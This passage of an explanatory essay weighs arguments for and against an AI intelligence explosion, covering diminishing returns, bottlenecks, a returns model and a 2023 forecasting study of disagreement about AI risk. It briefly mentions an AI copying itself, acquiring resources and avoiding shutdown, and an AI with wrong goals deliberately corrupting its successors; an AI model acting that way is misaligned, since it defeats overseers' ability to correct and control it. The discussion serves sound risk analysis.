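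The argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Walsh pointed out that if each generation of AI gains half as much as the one before, its intelligence never gets beyond double the starting level. Yampolskiy replied that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though each term is smaller than the last. That sum does pass Walsh's limit, but it grows far too slowly to resemble an explosion. If the first generation adds one unit of intelligence, it takes more than 12,000 generations to add ten.

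Yampolskiy's reply about human intelligence is weaker. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also compute whatever a universal computer can, but it doesn't improve itself. A better reply is that the argument for an explosion now depends on AI being good enough at AI research, not on human intelligence being special, and Walsh allowed that there might be some tipping point.

Yampolskiy compared the dog to an old computer chip that could recognise live speech if it ran faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", adds that AI might also surpass people by representing problems in better ways. The dog is a poor comparison for a lab that speeds up or copies an AI already capable of research, but it is a fairer reason to doubt that a million such copies would have ideas beyond any human researcher.

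None of Walsh's six arguments is about a shortage of chips, data or time, but recent critics rely heavily on such shortages. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper compares AI progress to liquid leaving a bottle. The narrow neck limits the flow however wide the rest of the bottle is, and one component that is hard to improve, such as storage, could likewise hold back all the others.

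The same issue divides two of the best-known groups of advocates and critics. In a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the AI 2027 team expects automated AI research to cause an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect external bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI can't remove these bottlenecks by improving its own design, because it has to learn from being used in the world. They also admit that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

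The two groups agreed on much more than they had expected. They all thought that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that AI as capable as top people at virtually everything would not be a "normal technology" if it arrived within a decade. They also predicted that AI still won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks less likely, because by late 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, although people had chosen the problems.

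### What advocates have dropped

Advocates no longer defend some of the claims that critics find easiest to mock, such as infinite progress. Sandberg found hardly anyone defending it, and Walsh noted that many proponents of the Singularity argued only for exponential growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as a sign that their model has broken down, not as a forecast.

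Advocates also rely much less on a universal law of acceleration. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarises it, covers both biological evolution and technology:

1. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, and the next stage uses them, so progress is exponential.
2. As a process gets more effective, people or nature put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
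3. When one method reaches its limits, such as making transistors smaller, another replaces it and growth continues.

This theory is very ambitious, and its third step is the hardest to defend. New methods have often arrived when old ones reached their limits, but past replacements don't guarantee the next one. The current argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any such theory, and could be sound even if progress in medicine, transport and energy had been slowing for decades.

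The argument now centres on a feedback loop in software alone instead of on the law. In older models, by Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec, AI sped up improvements in computer hardware, while in the recent models that Ord describes, it improves its own efficiency. The move from hardware to software makes a faster explosion possible, because copying a program takes much less time than building a factory. It also makes the argument easier to test, since researchers can try to measure the returns to research effort. But the argument now depends far more on a few uncertain estimates from one industry.

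Even within the software loop, some assumptions matter more than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI cheaper to run from making it more capable. In its model, whichever has the lower returns determines whether progress accelerates indefinitely:

*overall returns = the lower of efficiency returns and capability returns*

Suppose the returns are 0.9 for efficiency and 3 for capability. The overall figure is then 0.9, so there is no explosion. Cutting the capability returns from 3 to 2 leaves the overall figure at 0.9. An explosion becomes possible if the efficiency returns rise from 0.9 to 1.1. Someone could therefore be right that AI is rapidly becoming more capable and still be wrong to expect an explosion.

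The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be one of the largest bottlenecks, and the possibility that AI develops superhuman research taste. It also assumes that some research tasks always need people, so it doesn't cover what would happen after full automation.

### What divided the two camps in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why informed people disagreed so much about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, debated each other and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists.

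| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people's mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

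Both groups were nearly certain that very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics, delays in adoption and a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people. Concerned participants thought human-level AI would speed up its own development, so superintelligence would soon follow.

They also disagreed about which uncertain steps to multiply. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, and concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for people to survive. With five steps that each have a 70% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 17% chance of extinction, while the concerned participants' method gives a 17% chance of survival. One participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Multiplication can't settle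 which default is right, because people choose one before multiplying.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the strongest was a hundredfold fall, within a month, in the compute needed for the best performance in a major area of AI. Participants treated such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself, and the median concerned participant put its chance at 16.5%. The best crux was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even that would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

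Neither group persuaded the other. For each group, one of the most informative events would be a change of mind among people who already shared its views, so some of the disagreement was about whose judgement to trust. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI, found that opponents on existential risk disagreed about causes and predictions rather than about which outcomes would be good, so evidence could in principle bring them together.

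The study is dated because its participants answered before AI agents could do much research. The researchers also chose them because they disagreed. The study's most useful result here is that participants agreed almost completely about whether AI would match human abilities, but their dates for AI taking over spanned 405 years.

### If progress stays fast but never explodes

If Naam is right that AI will come to improve itself autonomously but that the gains won't run away, many of the conclusions people associate with the Singularity would still hold. By one conversion, the recent pace of progress equals a ninefold gain in software efficiency each year, or about 6,600-fold over four years. An explosion that compressed those four years into four months would reach the same level, but society would have three years and eight months less to prepare.

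The economics writer Noah Smith takes a similar view in an introduction to Naam's essay. He has no firm opinion on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Naam says we already have superintelligence in narrow fields where a computer can check the answers, such as Go and parts of mathematics. Walsh also warned that AI would have a large impact on work and war even without a singularity, though he thought the impact might be less dramatic.

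The conclusions that depend on speed would be much weaker. Ord lists several dangers of rapid self-improvement:

- AI's abilities could outrun safety research and society's understanding of them.
- Each new model could be so much better than the last that nobody gets to learn from the mistakes of models in between.
- A lab a few months ahead could become impossible to catch.

All three dangers are less severe at a steady pace, although even today's pace may be too fast for governments. Ord also lists the danger that an AI with the wrong goals deliberately corrupts all its successors. That danger would remain, because it requires only that AI builds the next model, however slowly.

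Some safety advice would also still apply if there were no intelligence explosion. In the joint essay, both groups recommend that independent auditors regularly evaluate the most advanced models, that developers report in detail why they believe their systems are safe, and that people treat every AI system as possibly having the wrong goals.

A self-sustaining loop could keep going with the chips it already had. Without one, steady progress at the recent pace depends on companies continuing to buy more chips and pay for more research, so a fall in investment could slow AI down long before it far surpassed people.
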